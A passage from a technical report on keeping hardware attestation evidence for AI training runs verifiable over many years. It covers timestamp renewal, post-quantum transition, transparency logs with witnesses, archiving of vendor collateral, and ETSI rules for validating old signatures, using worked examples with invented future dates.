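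TUDA is also some way from being a standard. Fuchs and colleagues last revised the draft in July 2022, when its security considerations section was still a placeholder, and it expired the following January. TUDA could date evidence from a TPM in a training server, but not a TDX quote, which has no signed counter reading for it to use. A TDX quote can instead be dated with a public value and a timestamp.

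### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

Timestamp tokens have the same weaknesses as quotes. The authority's certificate expires, its key may leak, and somebody may break the signature algorithm or the hash function. The remedy in RFC 4998 is to get a new timestamp on the old one while it is still valid. An evidence record collects these timestamps in order, along with the hashes that connect them to the archived file.

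The cheaper of its two procedures, timestamp renewal, is for an expiring certificate or a weakening signature algorithm. The order of the steps matters:

1. Verify the old token while its certificate is still valid.
2. Add the authority's certificate chain and current revocation data to the token file.
3. Hash the token file and get a new token for that hash, from an authority whose certificate lasts longer or whose algorithm is stronger.
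4. Store the new token after the old one.

The revocation data go in before the new timestamp is made, so that the timestamp covers them too. An evidence record has a separate field for certificates and revocation data, but no timestamp protects that field, so a later checker would have to authenticate its contents some other way.

Timestamp renewal doesn't involve the archived files. The operator of the 2028 run could put all 4,368 hourly tokens into one hash tree and renew them with a single new token.

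An archive that renews a timestamp too late can lose its proof that evidence existed years earlier. Suppose the timestamping authority's certificate expires in June 2033 and the archivist renews the token in March 2034. RFC 4998 requires each token to still be valid when the next one begins, so the chain is broken, and the new token proves only that the quote existed by March 2034. If the chip's key leaked in 2031, the archive can no longer show that the quote is older than the leak, although it could have done so until June 2033.

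How much an old token still proves depends on why it failed. If its certificate only expired, the authority's key may have stayed secure, and an auditor might accept the old date with supporting evidence, such as the authority's record of issued tokens. If someone stole the key, or anyone could compute it, the token is very weak evidence of the date.

Gondrom and colleagues list the theft of an authority's key as a reason for timestamp renewal, but by the time anyone discovers the theft, renewal is too late to save the old date. A second record made in advance does save it. They recommend keeping at least two records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms. Two authorities with the same algorithm would protect against one stolen key but not against a break of the algorithm.

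### When the hash function weakens

A weakened hash function requires the more laborious procedure, hash-tree renewal. A token based on SHA-256 shows that a file with a certain SHA-256 hash existed in 2028. If someone learns to construct another file with the same hash, the token could refer to either. A new timestamp on the old token wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, so the archivist has to hash the original files again with a stronger function.

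With H₂ as the new hash function, the archivist computes three values for each file:

x = H₂(file)

y = H₂(all earlier timestamps for that file, with their tree hashes)

z = H₂(x ‖ y)

The values z then become the bottom row of a new tree, and the archivist gets a timestamp for its root. Including y ties the file to its old tokens, so it keeps its original date.

The archivist has to read every file again. If the archive contains 26 weekly checkpoints of two terabytes each, reading them at one gigabyte per second takes a little over 14 hours. That is manageable, but the archivist cannot renew a deleted file.

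The renewal also has to include the files whose hashes appear in the quotes. A quote from 2028 identifies the finished model by a hash, and nobody can replace that hash with a stronger one, because the chip's signature covers it. If the hash function fails, a developer might construct another model with the same hash and claim that the quote refers to it. A new timestamp on the model file, made before the failure, would show that the file existed before anyone could make a substitute. The software image and the event log need new timestamps for the same reason.

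Archivists will usually get some warning before a hash function becomes too weak to protect existing timestamps. Researchers tend to find collisions first, meaning pairs of files constructed together to have the same hash. A cheat can exploit a collision only by preparing both files before getting a timestamp for one of them. To replace a file that already has a timestamp, the cheat would have to make a different file that matches its hash, which is much harder.

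If a developer encrypts weights or training data before storing them with an outside archive, a timestamp on the encrypted file dates the encrypted version. Gondrom and colleagues warn that someone might be able to decrypt the same file to something else by choosing a different key or method. They also note that a developer who keeps only the unencrypted file must be able to re-encrypt it to exactly the same bits. As a simple precaution, the developer can also put the hash of the unencrypted file in the tree.

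### Checking a chain of timestamps

Suppose an archivist has done the following for a quote from March 2028. The dates after 2026 are invented.

| Date | What the archivist did | Signature on the new token | Hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2028 | Got a token from authority A for that hour's quotes | RSA | SHA-256 |
| November 2030 | Got a token from authority B for A's token | Post-quantum | SHA-256 |
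| May 2036 | Got a token from authority C for the files and all earlier tokens | Post-quantum | SHA3-512 |

A post-quantum algorithm is one designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. An auditor who opens the archive in March 2038 checks that:

- the quote's SHA-256 hash leads through A's tree to the root in A's token
- B's token covers A's token, which was still valid in November 2030
- C's token covers the quote's new hash joined to a hash of the earlier tokens, and B's token was still valid in May 2036
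- SHA-256 was still secure in May 2036
- C's token is valid today.

If all of this holds, the quote existed by 15 March 2028. The date comes from A's token, and the other two only keep that token usable. Until the next renewal, the archivist only has to monitor C's certificate and the algorithms used in C's token.

The auditor judges A's and B's tokens as of past dates, so the archive must include evidence of what experts thought of each algorithm at the time. RFC 4998's examples of such evidence include statements that 1024-bit RSA is valid until 2008 and the hash function SHA-1 until 2010.

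### How long today's algorithms will last

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the signature algorithms used for attestations and their timestamps. TDX quotes use ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, with 256-bit keys. AMD's reports and NVIDIA's GPU reports use ECDSA with 384-bit keys, and AMD's root and intermediate certificates use 4096-bit RSA. Timestamp authorities mostly use RSA with keys of at least 2048 bits, although some use ECDSA.

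On 27 October 2026, NIST published its final plan for replacing quantum-vulnerable algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates these algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm, but at their own risk. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes, so an archive can't delay it by moving to a longer RSA key.

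Some US federal systems have less time. An executive order from June 2026 requires "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031, as Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. A private AI developer isn't bound by these dates, but its auditors will probably consider them. If an authority can request the file of a 2028 training run until January 2039, the algorithm used to sign its quotes will be disallowed for the last three years of that period.

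No quantum computer can break RSA or ECDSA yet, EconoTimes notes, but Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and others that one might appear within five years. An archivist can prepare by renewing all RSA and ECDSA timestamps with post-quantum ones before the end of 2030. A signature takes 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, compared with 384 bytes for 3072-bit RSA, according to Regenscheid (2026) at NIST. The difference is negligible when one timestamp token covers thousands of quotes.

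Old keys are also becoming easier to break with ordinary computers. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. Factoring a 1024-bit key would take only about 200 times as much work, according to the usual formula for the best known factoring method on such computers.

Factoring a 2048-bit key takes about 200 billion times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one, so ordinary computers pose no immediate threat to new timestamps. A token with a 1024-bit signature that was never renewed is at greater risk. An archivist who followed the example dates in RFC 4998 would have replaced that token by 2008.

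Post-quantum algorithms carry their own risk because they are newer. The signature algorithm Rainbow had reached the final round of NIST's search for post-quantum standards when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) describes computing a private key in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. NIST did not include Rainbow among the algorithms it selected that July.

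NIST's timetable gives archivists years to replace RSA, but an attack like Beullens's could appear at any time. An archivist whose only timestamp used the broken algorithm might not be able to renew it in time. Archivists therefore have good reason to follow the advice to keep two records and, for the next few years, to use a post-quantum signature on one and a conventional signature on the other. A forger would then have to break both algorithms to backdate both records.

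Hash functions should last longer than signature algorithms. According to Regenscheid's slides on the draft of NIST's plan, NIST would keep approving hash functions and other symmetric methods that have at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. SHA-256 has that much security even against collision attacks. Based on what is known now, an archive will need to renew its signatures well before it has to reread all its files to hash them again.

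### Quotes that outlive their signature algorithm

Suppose that in 2036 somebody builds a quantum computer that can break ECDSA. It could compute a chip's private key from the public key in the certificate that comes with every TDX quote, so for an archive, every chip's key would in effect leak on the same day. It could also compute Intel's private signing keys, which would let a forger produce certificates, revocation lists and TCB info with any date.

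A quote with proof that it existed in March 2028 would still be evidence after someone could compute the chip's key. The checker verifies its ECDSA signature in the ordinary way. The proof shows that an identical file existed before anyone could compute the key, so only the chip could have made the signature, unless the key had leaked some other way by then.

The timestamp proves when the quote existed only if the hash function connecting them stayed secure until the archivist renewed the tree with a stronger one. The archivist must also have replaced any RSA or ECDSA timestamp with a post-quantum one before those signature schemes were broken, because a forger who can compute an authority's key can also backdate tokens to 2028. Intel's collateral and certificates need timestamps that meet the same conditions, since after the break a checker couldn't otherwise tell the real TCB info of March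 2028 from a forgery.

An operator can also date a root hash without a signature, for example by printing it in a newspaper that libraries keep. A checker who finds the hash in the issue of 16 March 2028 needs only the hash function and the library's copy, so this would work even if every signature algorithm from 2028 had failed.

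## Public logs of evidence, vendor collateral and policies

Printing a root hash in a newspaper both dates it and makes it public, while a timestamp authority only dates it. If a developer must publish a hash of every version of its training record, an auditor can discover a second version that timestamps alone would not reveal.

A transparency log, the append-only public record that Atlas also uses, makes such publication routine. The best-known logs list website certificates. Laurie (2021) points out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that these logs ensure that the people concerned can discover a bad certificate, but do not prevent anyone from issuing one.

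### Proving that an entry is there and that nothing has changed

The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree like the one that lets a single timestamp cover thousands of quotes, except that this tree keeps growing. The operator periodically signs the current root, producing a signed tree head, or checkpoint.

The operator proves that the log includes an entry in the same way as for a quote under a shared timestamp. The proof needs three hashes for a log with eight entries and about thirty for a log with a billion.

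A different proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. Let p be the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, q the hash for entries 5 and 6, and r the hash for entries 7 and 8. Then

old root = H(p ‖ q)

new root = H(p ‖ H(q ‖ r))

The operator supplies p, q and r, and the auditor computes both roots. If the operator had changed, removed or reordered any of the first six entries, p or q would differ and the first line would no longer give the saved root. The auditor doesn't need to download the entries.

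### Witnesses

An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, showing auditors one that lacks an embarrassing entry and everyone else one that includes it. Both trees only grow, so each passes its own checks. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* calls this a split-view attack and describes the usual defence, independent witnesses. A witness stores the last tree head it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests proof that the log has only grown, and signs the new head if the proof is correct. Once the two trees differ, an honest witness that has signed a head from one will not sign later heads from the other.

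A single witness knows only what the operator showed it, so a checker should require signatures from several. If there are n witnesses and the checker requires k of them, two conflicting histories can both pass only if at least

2k − n

witnesses signed both. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, three would have to be dishonest or have lost their keys. With a requirement of three, one would be enough.

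Some witnesses also sign the time they saw the tree head. Their signatures then date the log's contents without relying on the log operator's clock.

Public witness services are still at an early stage. Transparency.dev lists Google's staging witnesses and describes the production service as in preparation. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng promises to support its testing and staging witnesses until 21 December 2029, with new keys every year, and says its production witness is under construction. A developer training a model in 2028 should save each witness's public key with its signature, since the witness may no longer exist when an auditor opens the file in 2038.

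### Logging evidence without revealing it

A public log doesn't need to contain the attestation evidence itself, which can be confidential. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025), the last draft of what is now RFC 9943, lets a developer log a signed statement about a file's hash if the file is too large or sensitive to send. For a training run, one entry an hour with the Merkle root of that hour's quotes would be enough.

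Hashes in a public log can still reveal information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to infer the order in which someone built and signed files. If a developer logged each machine's quotes separately, competitors could count the machines and see when training stopped for repairs. Logging one hourly root for all the machines hides how many there are, but not how long the run lasted.

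A hash also hides a file's contents only if nobody can guess them. A quote is safe because its signature is unpredictable, but a short file of training settings may have only a few thousand plausible versions, so someone could hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing it prevents this.

*Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (Red Hat, 2023), about the open-source attestation tool Keylime, argues for leaving the evidence out of the log. A TPM signs Keylime's evidence, so any alteration invalidates the signature. An earlier record passed off as a later one repeats an old nonce and has an out-of-sequence counter reading. This reasoning fails if the TPM's key leaks, and it applies only partly to TDX quotes, which have no signed counter. Evidence that has to last ten years should therefore go into the log as well.

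### Policies and reference values

Logging a policy, such as a relying party's minimum firmware versions for AMD machines, is even more important than logging the evidence because no chip signs the policy. Red Hat's rule is that a policy may not be altered retroactively, "even (and especially) by its authors".

Keylime's developers planned to record policy signatures in a log, along with the records that link each TPM's permanent identity to the key that signs its quotes. The component that creates those links has to be trustworthy. If an attacker takes it over, the log shows which links the component created, and therefore which evidence is in doubt.

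A developer could still log both a strict policy and a lax one in January 2028, then show an auditor whichever suited the results. RFC 9943 partly remedies this by requiring every statement to name its issuer and subject. If all the entries for a run use the same subject name, the auditor can find both policies and treat the later one as replacing the earlier. The auditor should judge which is later by their order in the log, because Birkholz and colleagues caution that the issuer may have signed them in a different order.

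Reference values, such as the hash of the training image, are also more useful if the developer logs them before the run. A match in the quotes then shows that the machines ran the image the developer had declared, whereas a match with a hash logged afterwards shows only that the developer knows what it ran. The entry should cover the source code and build instructions as well.

### What Intel published on a given day

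Intel signs its TCB info, so nobody needs a log to establish who wrote it, but the signature does not show what Intel's server sent other people on the same day.

In August 2023, after the disclosure of Downfall, blockchain developers who relied on SGX were following the TCB recovery and requested the new TCB info for a type of Xeon processor. Intel's service identifies the type by a hexadecimal code, in which upper-case and lower-case letters mean the same thing. But the service returned the new TCB info when the code's letter was in one case and the old, insecure version when it was in the other. The developers tried to save the responses in the Internet Archive, but it couldn't handle some of the request's parameters.

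A program that received the old version could not tell from the signature that it was old, because Intel signs every version. To notice, somebody had to save the response and compare it with the responses other people received, and few programs did either. The developers therefore called for an independent public mirror that would copy and timestamp everything Intel publishes. They suggested, among other options, putting it on a blockchain.

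Such a mirror could let an auditor distinguish a mistake from misconduct, but only if it recorded the exact request along with the response. Suppose a developer's file from August 2023 contains the old TCB info. The developer may have chosen it because the new version would have given a worse status, or may have received it by accident after typing a capital letter in the request. A mirror that kept only one list for each processor would not show that differently typed requests returned different versions.

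A mirror would also preserve the recovery 19 collateral from both before and after Intel's correction. The two editions apparently have the same evaluation number.

Anyone can log Intel's files, but a log entry shows only that somebody had the file by a certain date. Intel may already have published a newer file that nobody logged. Daily downloads by several organisations with no stake in the training run would make such a gap less likely, and a log run by Intel would be better still.

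### Automata's on-chain store

The company Automata has built *Onchain PCCS*, which is close to the mirror those developers wanted. It keeps Intel's certificates, revocation data and TCB info in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It mainly serves other smart contracts that need to verify quotes but cannot download files from Intel.

Automata has two kinds of contract for TCB info:

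| | Unversioned contracts | Versioned contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Address | One for all recoveries | A separate one for each TCB evaluation data number |
| Who can add data | Anyone | Users ask for an update through Automata's dashboard |
| What can replace a stored file | A file with the same or a higher evaluation number | A newer file with the same evaluation number |

An auditor in 2033 who wants the TCB info that was current on 15 March 2028 could not get it from the unversioned contract, which by then holds TCB info from later recoveries and cannot revert to an earlier version.

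The versioned contract is more promising. If the auditor knows which evaluation number was current that day, the contract at that number's address may still have the TCB info for that number, even though Intel's service has stopped supplying it. But the retrieval function, as Automata documents it, takes only the technology (SGX or TDX), the processor type and the format version, so the auditor can't request the file by date. Intel regularly reissues TCB info under the same number, and each update replaces the one before, so the auditor would get the last edition stored. That edition usually has the same statuses as the one from March 2028, but they would differ after a correction like the one for recovery 19.

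Nobody can fill the gaps later either, because the contract rejects TCB info that has expired or is older than what it already has. This is sensible for live checks, but it means that an edition nobody uploaded in 2028 cannot be added to the store later.

An auditor could also find the right edition less directly, through the blockchain's history. Whoever updates the contract sends it the complete signed TCB info in a transaction, which the blockchain records with an approximate time. The auditor could search for the last update before 15 March 2028 and recover both the file and a date for it. This would work if someone uploaded that edition at the time and someone still has the blockchain's complete history, which many of the computers on a blockchain don't keep. The store is therefore a reasonable backup for the operator's own copies but a poor replacement for them.

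### Rekor

Rekor is the public log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. AI companies have begun to use Sigstore's tools too. The project's list of adoptions includes the signing of models in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, from July 2025.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of the Rekor log in October 2025, which the project intended to make the default. Sigstore now says the public service will stay on version 1 by default "for the foreseeable future", because version 2 requires changes to client software and the move to post-quantum signatures will require further changes. Version 2 is running, and developers can choose to use it. Sigstore has promised a year's notice before it closes version 1 to new entries.

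The choice of version affects what an archive needs:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | One address | A new log at a new address from time to time |
| Date of entry | Signed timestamp from the log | None; the client gets one from a separate timestamp authority |
| Search | An index, without guarantees | No index yet |
| RFC 3161 timestamp tokens | Can be entries | No entry type of their own |
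| Copies of attestations | Support being phased out | None |

The missing index in version 2 is a serious drawback for an auditor checking whether a developer logged another version of its training record. The auditor would have to read through the log or rely on somebody who has monitored it. Sigstore is planning a separate index that users can verify, and in August 2025 it published a searchable copy of the public log for researchers.

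Sigstore expects to shut down the 2025 log of version 2 once a 2026 log is in place. Its announcement includes no plan for keeping retired logs readable. Sigstore instead advises users to save the inclusion proof they receive when they upload an entry.

### SCITT and its receipts

The IETF's SCITT group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) writes standards for logs of signed statements of any kind. Three relevant standards came out in 2026:

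- RFC 9921, from February, in which Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert (2026) define how to include an RFC 3161 timestamp in a message in COSE, the compact signature format that SCITT uses.
- RFC 9942, from June. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, define signed receipts that prove facts about a log, such as the inclusion of an entry.
- RFC 9943, also from June, which describes the whole system.

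Under RFC 9943, a developer signs a statement and sends it to a log operator. The operator checks the signature and its own registration rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The developer attaches the receipt to the statement and can collect more receipts from other logs. Anyone with the log's public key can verify a receipt without contacting the operator.

Operators must log their registration rules and accepted root certificates, and apply the most recently logged rules. They must also give auditors enough information to repeat the original checks, including the collateral for verifying each statement's signature. These requirements suit an archive unusually well, but Birkholz and colleagues leave the storage and management of statements outside the standard, so it does not require operators to keep old logs readable for any particular period.

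The rest of the work is unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, a standard interface for submitting statements is with the RFC editors, and the IETF's steering group will consider one receipt format on 17 December 2026. The working group adopted a draft for another format in November. Individuals have also submitted dozens of related drafts, which have no official standing. Many of these cover how to record what AI agents do.

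### When the operator closes the log

An operator can take a certificate log offline within months of announcing it. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced in August 2025 that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free website certificates, would stop adding to its older logs on 30 November and shut them down on 28 February 2026.

*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the closure of a log. The operators stopped accepting entries on 13 January and took the log offline on 19 January. They had planned to leave a copy with the Internet Archive, but the log exceeded the Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. They instead offered it as a torrent, which is available only as long as somebody keeps sharing it, and asked for suggestions on where to store it long term. After complaints that the shutdown would set off false alarms in monitoring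 software, they made the log readable again for the time being.

Closing a certificate log does little harm because its certificates have expired and browsers no longer accept them. But a training archive's log starts to matter when certificates expire. If a chip's certificate expires in 2035, an auditor in 2038 has to rely on the log entries.

A developer who saved its receipts can still prove after the log closes that its own entries were in it. Without a complete copy of the log, however, an auditor can't look for other entries, such as a second training record or a stricter policy that the developer may not want to disclose. A receipt then proves little more than a timestamp would. Someone other than the developer should therefore keep a complete copy, along with the last tree head and the witnesses' signatures on it.

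If a six-month run adds one entry an hour, the log has 4,368 entries and takes up a few megabytes, which is small enough for a regulator, a customer and an auditor to each keep a copy. *CLL* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, describes a suitable design, in which the operator keeps its own log of hashes and sends the signed tree heads to outside witnesses. With this design, the developer could run the log itself, as long as the witnesses are independent.

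### Keys that age

If a quantum computer could compute the private keys of a log and its witnesses, a forger could create an alternative history of the log. The tree's hashes would remain secure, so an auditor who had a genuine tree head from before the break could still expose the forgery. An archivist can preserve proof of that tree head's date by renewing its timestamps, as with any other file.

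The tools for post-quantum logs already exist. Transparency.dev reports that Google's TrustFabric team has added ML-DSA signatures to its log software and that the team's staging witnesses now sign with ML-DSA. Sigstore is further behind. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a design that would rebuild Sigstore's signatures around the log and a signed checkpoint, but the public service has not yet made the change.

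Under RFC 9943, a developer can ask for a new receipt for an old statement, and the log's operator may sign that receipt with a newer key or algorithm. This is a convenient way to replace ageing signatures while the log is open.

### False entries

A log records statements whether or not they are true, and like a timestamp, it cannot show that the developer forged a quote during the run. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement.

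Someone also has to check the log for unexpected entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who releases a malicious software package and has its checksum logged like any other. The log helps only if the package's real author notices the entry. An AI developer should likewise watch for entries under its name that it did not make, since these would mean someone else has its signing key.

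### Evidence that nobody logged

A log makes entries hard to remove, but it doesn't stop a developer from leaving them out. If the machines ran the wrong software for three days in April, the developer could log nothing for those days. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another individual draft, makes the general point that chains of hashes reveal the removal of records but are "silent about records that were never created".

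The developer can make such gaps visible by committing to a schedule before the run starts. For a run from 1 January to 30 June 2028 on 1,000 machines, the first log entry could contain:

- the subject name of the run and the identity of every processor
- the appraisal policy and the hash of the training image
- a promise to log one numbered entry every hour, with the number of quotes it covers
- a promise to log a closing entry with the hash of the finished model.

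An auditor then knows to expect 4,368 hourly entries and 4,368,000 quotes. If entries 2,401 to 2,472 are missing, the developer has to explain a three-day gap in the evidence. The closing entry guards against a developer who stops logging in May and claims that the run ended then. The remaining entries would all be genuine and in order, so the auditor could tell that some were missing only because the developer had promised a closing entry.

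Training runs are interrupted when machines fail and when operators add replacements or restart servers to install firmware. The schedule should require the developer to log each interruption within a day or so, before the developer knows whether anyone will ask about it, because an explanation written at the time is much more believable than one written ten years later.

The log can also be unavailable. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability for Rekor version 1, which allows nearly 44 hours of downtime a year. A developer that depends on one log could miss several hourly entries during an outage, and a dishonest developer could blame missing entries on an outage that never happened. Using a second log addresses both problems.

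*VTL* (2026), an individual draft for sensor data, uses a similar arrangement. Records go into numbered segments, each segment closes after a fixed interval, and an outside service timestamps it. The format would need to be adapted for attestations.

A schedule covers only the machines on its list. The developer could train on another cluster and log nothing about it, or start five runs under five company names and present the one with the best record. To detect either, an auditor needs records from someone other than the developer, such as the cloud provider's list of the machines it rented out. If the developer owns the data centre, electricity bills and network records from outside suppliers may be the nearest substitute.

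## Rules for validating old signatures, applied to attestations

Timestamps and logs can give an auditor reliable dates, but the auditor still needs a rule for using those dates to judge a quote whose certificate has expired. European practice for electronic signatures has such a rule, because contracts and official documents often have to stay verifiable after the signer's certificate expires.

The rule is in EN 319 102-1, a standard from the European standards body ETSI. ETSI adopted the current version, 1.4.1, on 17 June 2024, according to SIST's Slovenian edition, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2024). Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the same version as current in its *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2026), and the EU's 2025 regulation on qualified validation services, on EUR-Lex, also cites it. ETSI's July 2021 draft gives the procedure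 for old signatures step by step, and the current edition has the same headings for it.

The standard covers only whether a signature is technically valid and leaves its legal effect to the law. A validator returns TOTAL-PASSED, TOTAL-FAILED or INDETERMINATE. An INDETERMINATE result comes with a code for the reason. REVOKED_NO_POE, for example, means that the issuer revoked the certificate and the validator has no proof of existence (POE) showing that the signature is older than the revocation. An auditor can then look for a timestamp from before the revocation. NVIDIA's older result format reports only true or false, without a reason.

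### Finding a safe date in the past

The validator starts from today and moves a date, which ETSI calls the control time, backwards until it can rely on every certificate in the chain. It then checks whether the signature already existed by that date. With T as the control time, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect proofs of existence for the signature, the certificates and the revocation data.
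2. Build the chain up to a trusted root and check it as of a date on which its certificates had not expired.
3. Set T to today.
4. Take the certificates in order, from the one just below the root down to the signer's. For each:
   - Find revocation data that the issuer published before T, with proof that both the data and the certificate existed by T. If there are none, stop with INDETERMINATE.
   - If the issuer revoked the certificate, move T back to the time of revocation.
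   - If it didn't, but the newest data are too old to vouch for T, move T back to the date of the data.
   - If an algorithm used in the certificate or the data was no longer considered reliable at T, move T back to the last date on which it was.
5. Let t be the earliest date by which the signature provably existed. Accept the signature if

start of the signer's certificate ≤ t < end of the signer's certificate, and t ≤ T

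The rule needs one adjustment for TDX quotes, because the attestation key that signs a quote has no certificate, only a statement signed with the chip's certification key (PCK). The auditor can treat the quote and that statement as a single signed object and apply the rule to the PCK certificate. The quote file contains both the quote and the statement, so one timestamp covers them.

### The procedure on an archived quote

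Suppose an auditor opens an archive on 1 March 2038 and works from it offline. It contains the following items, with timestamps that the archivist renewed in time:

| Item | Date |
|---|---|
| Quote | Timestamp from 15 March 2028 |
| PCK certificate | Valid from 3 January 2028 to 3 January 2035 |
| Last revocation list for PCK certificates | Issued 10 December 2034, timestamp from the next day |
| Last revocation list from Intel's root | Issued 2 April 2035, timestamp from the next day |

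Neither list contains a certificate from this chain. The intermediate authority's certificate is valid until 2041, and the auditor's policy accepts the ECDSA signature algorithm until the end of 2035.

The auditor sets T to 1 March 2038 and begins with the intermediate certificate. Intel had not revoked it, but the revocation list dates from 2 April 2035 and is too old to show the certificate's status in 2038, so the auditor moves T back to the list's date. ECDSA was still acceptable then. The auditor then checks the PCK certificate. Its revocation list predates T and doesn't include the certificate, but the list was issued on 10 December 2034 for 30 days and is too old to show the certificate's status in April 2035. The auditor therefore moves T back to 10 December 2034. The quote provably existed by 15 March 2028, which is before T and within the certificate's lifetime, so the quote passes.

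Changing one or two facts changes the outcome:

| Change to the example | T | Quote provably existed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 December 2034 | 15 March 2028 | Passes |
| Intel revoked the PCK certificate on 1 September 2031 | 1 September 2031 | 15 March 2028 | Passes |
| The same, and the quote's first timestamp is from May 2033 | 1 September 2031 | May 2033 | Indeterminate |
| The quote has no timestamp | 10 December 2034 | 1 March 2038 | Indeterminate |

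The order in which Intel issued the lists matters too. If the last root list the archivist saved had been the one from April 2034, T would have moved back to that month. The auditor could not have used the PCK list from December, because Intel issued it after T, and would have had to use an older one, perhaps from June 2028. This quote would still pass, but a quote first timestamped in 2030 would not. An archivist should therefore save a root list issued after the last PCK list.

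A revocation list published after January 2035 would not help validate the PCK certificate. Under ETSI's rules, a revocation list counts only if the issuer published it before the certificate expired, unless the issuer states that the list also includes expired certificates.

The procedure normally starts from today because it assumes that the root is still trustworthy. If the root had failed on a known date, the validator would start from that date instead. ETSI calls this case "very exotic", but it is more plausible for an attestation archive because a quantum computer that could break ECDSA would break Intel's root along with everything below it.

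The auditor has to repeat the procedure for every other signed file the verdict depends on, such as the TCB info, the GPU report and the RIMs. Each has its own chain, and the weakest one limits what the auditor can conclude.

### Where the signing date comes from

A validator can take the signing date t from a timestamp, but ETSI also lets the person running the check supply a date from a notary, another witness or the signer's own statement. ETSI gives the signer's statement only "prima facie" value, meaning that a checker may accept it until somebody disputes it. If a validator is given the developer's own date for a quote, it can return a pass that rests entirely on the developer's word. An auditor who gets a validation report from someone else should check where its signing date came from.

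*Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) argues that Estonia's established national scheme does not reliably prove when someone signed a document, although many lawyers and technologists believe it does. The paper also concludes that in practice the scheme fails to meet the legal requirement to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

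A policy can limit the delay between the claimed signing time and the timestamp. If the limit is a day and the signer claims noon on 15 March, the timestamp must be from before noon on 16 March. A TDX quote has no field for a claimed signing time, so it can't pass this test under ETSI's rule. An auditor could instead measure the delay from the publication of a dated public value inside the quote. That would be stricter, since the signer can't choose when an outsider publishes the value.

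### The shell and chain models

Two definitions of a valid certificate chain are in use, and they can give different results for the same quote. In the shell model, all the certificates must be valid at one given time. In the chain model, each authority's certificate must be valid when the authority uses it to issue the next certificate, and the signer's certificate must be valid when the signer signs.

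Suppose Intel's intermediate authority issues a PCK certificate for a machine on 3 January 2028. On 1 June 2031 Intel replaces the intermediate certificate with a newer one and revokes the old one as superseded, although nobody has stolen its key. The machine keeps its PCK certificate, and in February 2032 it signs a quote for a fine-tuning run, with a timestamp from the same day. Assume that Intel still publishes the status of the PCK certificate.

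| Model | What the auditor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Were both certificates valid in February 2032? | No, the intermediate was already revoked |
| Chain | Was the intermediate valid in January 2028, and the PCK certificate in February 2032? | Yes |

ETSI's procedure gives the same two results. Under the shell model, any revocation moves T back to the revocation time, here June 2031, so the quote is too late. Under the chain model, a revocation moves T only if the reason is key compromise or is unknown.

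A quote can also pass the shell model and fail the chain model. Suppose Intel issues a new certificate for the same intermediate key in 2030, and the archivist throws away the old one. A quote signed in 2031 passes the shell model because the PCK certificate and the new intermediate certificate were both valid on the day of signing. It fails the chain model because the PCK certificate was issued in January 2028, before the new intermediate certificate existed. Keeping the original intermediate certificate avoids the problem.

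Intel's verification library compares all the collateral with one date, and NVIDIA's tools check every certificate on the day they run, so both are closer to the shell model. The shell model is also the safer default for an auditor, since it doesn't depend on the vendor giving an accurate reason for a revocation. However, it can reject a genuine quote because a certificate was routinely replaced. In that case an auditor could report the results under both models, but should choose which model decides the verdict before seeing either result. If a quote was timestamped within hours of signing, while the whole chain was valid, the choice of model will rarely affect the verdict.

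### Four levels of archived signature

European signature formats come in four levels. In the standard for signatures in PDF files, EVS (2024), the Estonian edition, describes each level as meeting all the requirements of the levels below it. The levels correspond fairly well to what an attestation archive may contain:

| Level | Contents of an archived signature | Equivalent for a training run |
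|---|---|---|
| B-B | The signature and the signer's certificate | Raw quotes and GPU reports, with the chips' certificates |
| B-T | Also a timestamp on the signature | Also a timestamp for each quote and report, usually through a hash tree |
| B-LT | Also the certificates and revocation data needed for validation | Also Intel's lists, NVIDIA's OCSP responses, TCB info and RIMs |
| B-LTA | Also timestamps over all of this, which the archivist renews | The same |

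At level B-B, an auditor can no longer confirm a signature once its certificate expires. A timestamp solves most of the problem if the issuer later revokes the certificate. ETSI notes that a timestamp does not always help with expiry, because some issuers provide no revocation data for expired certificates. Level B-LT addresses this by keeping a copy of the revocation data in the archive.

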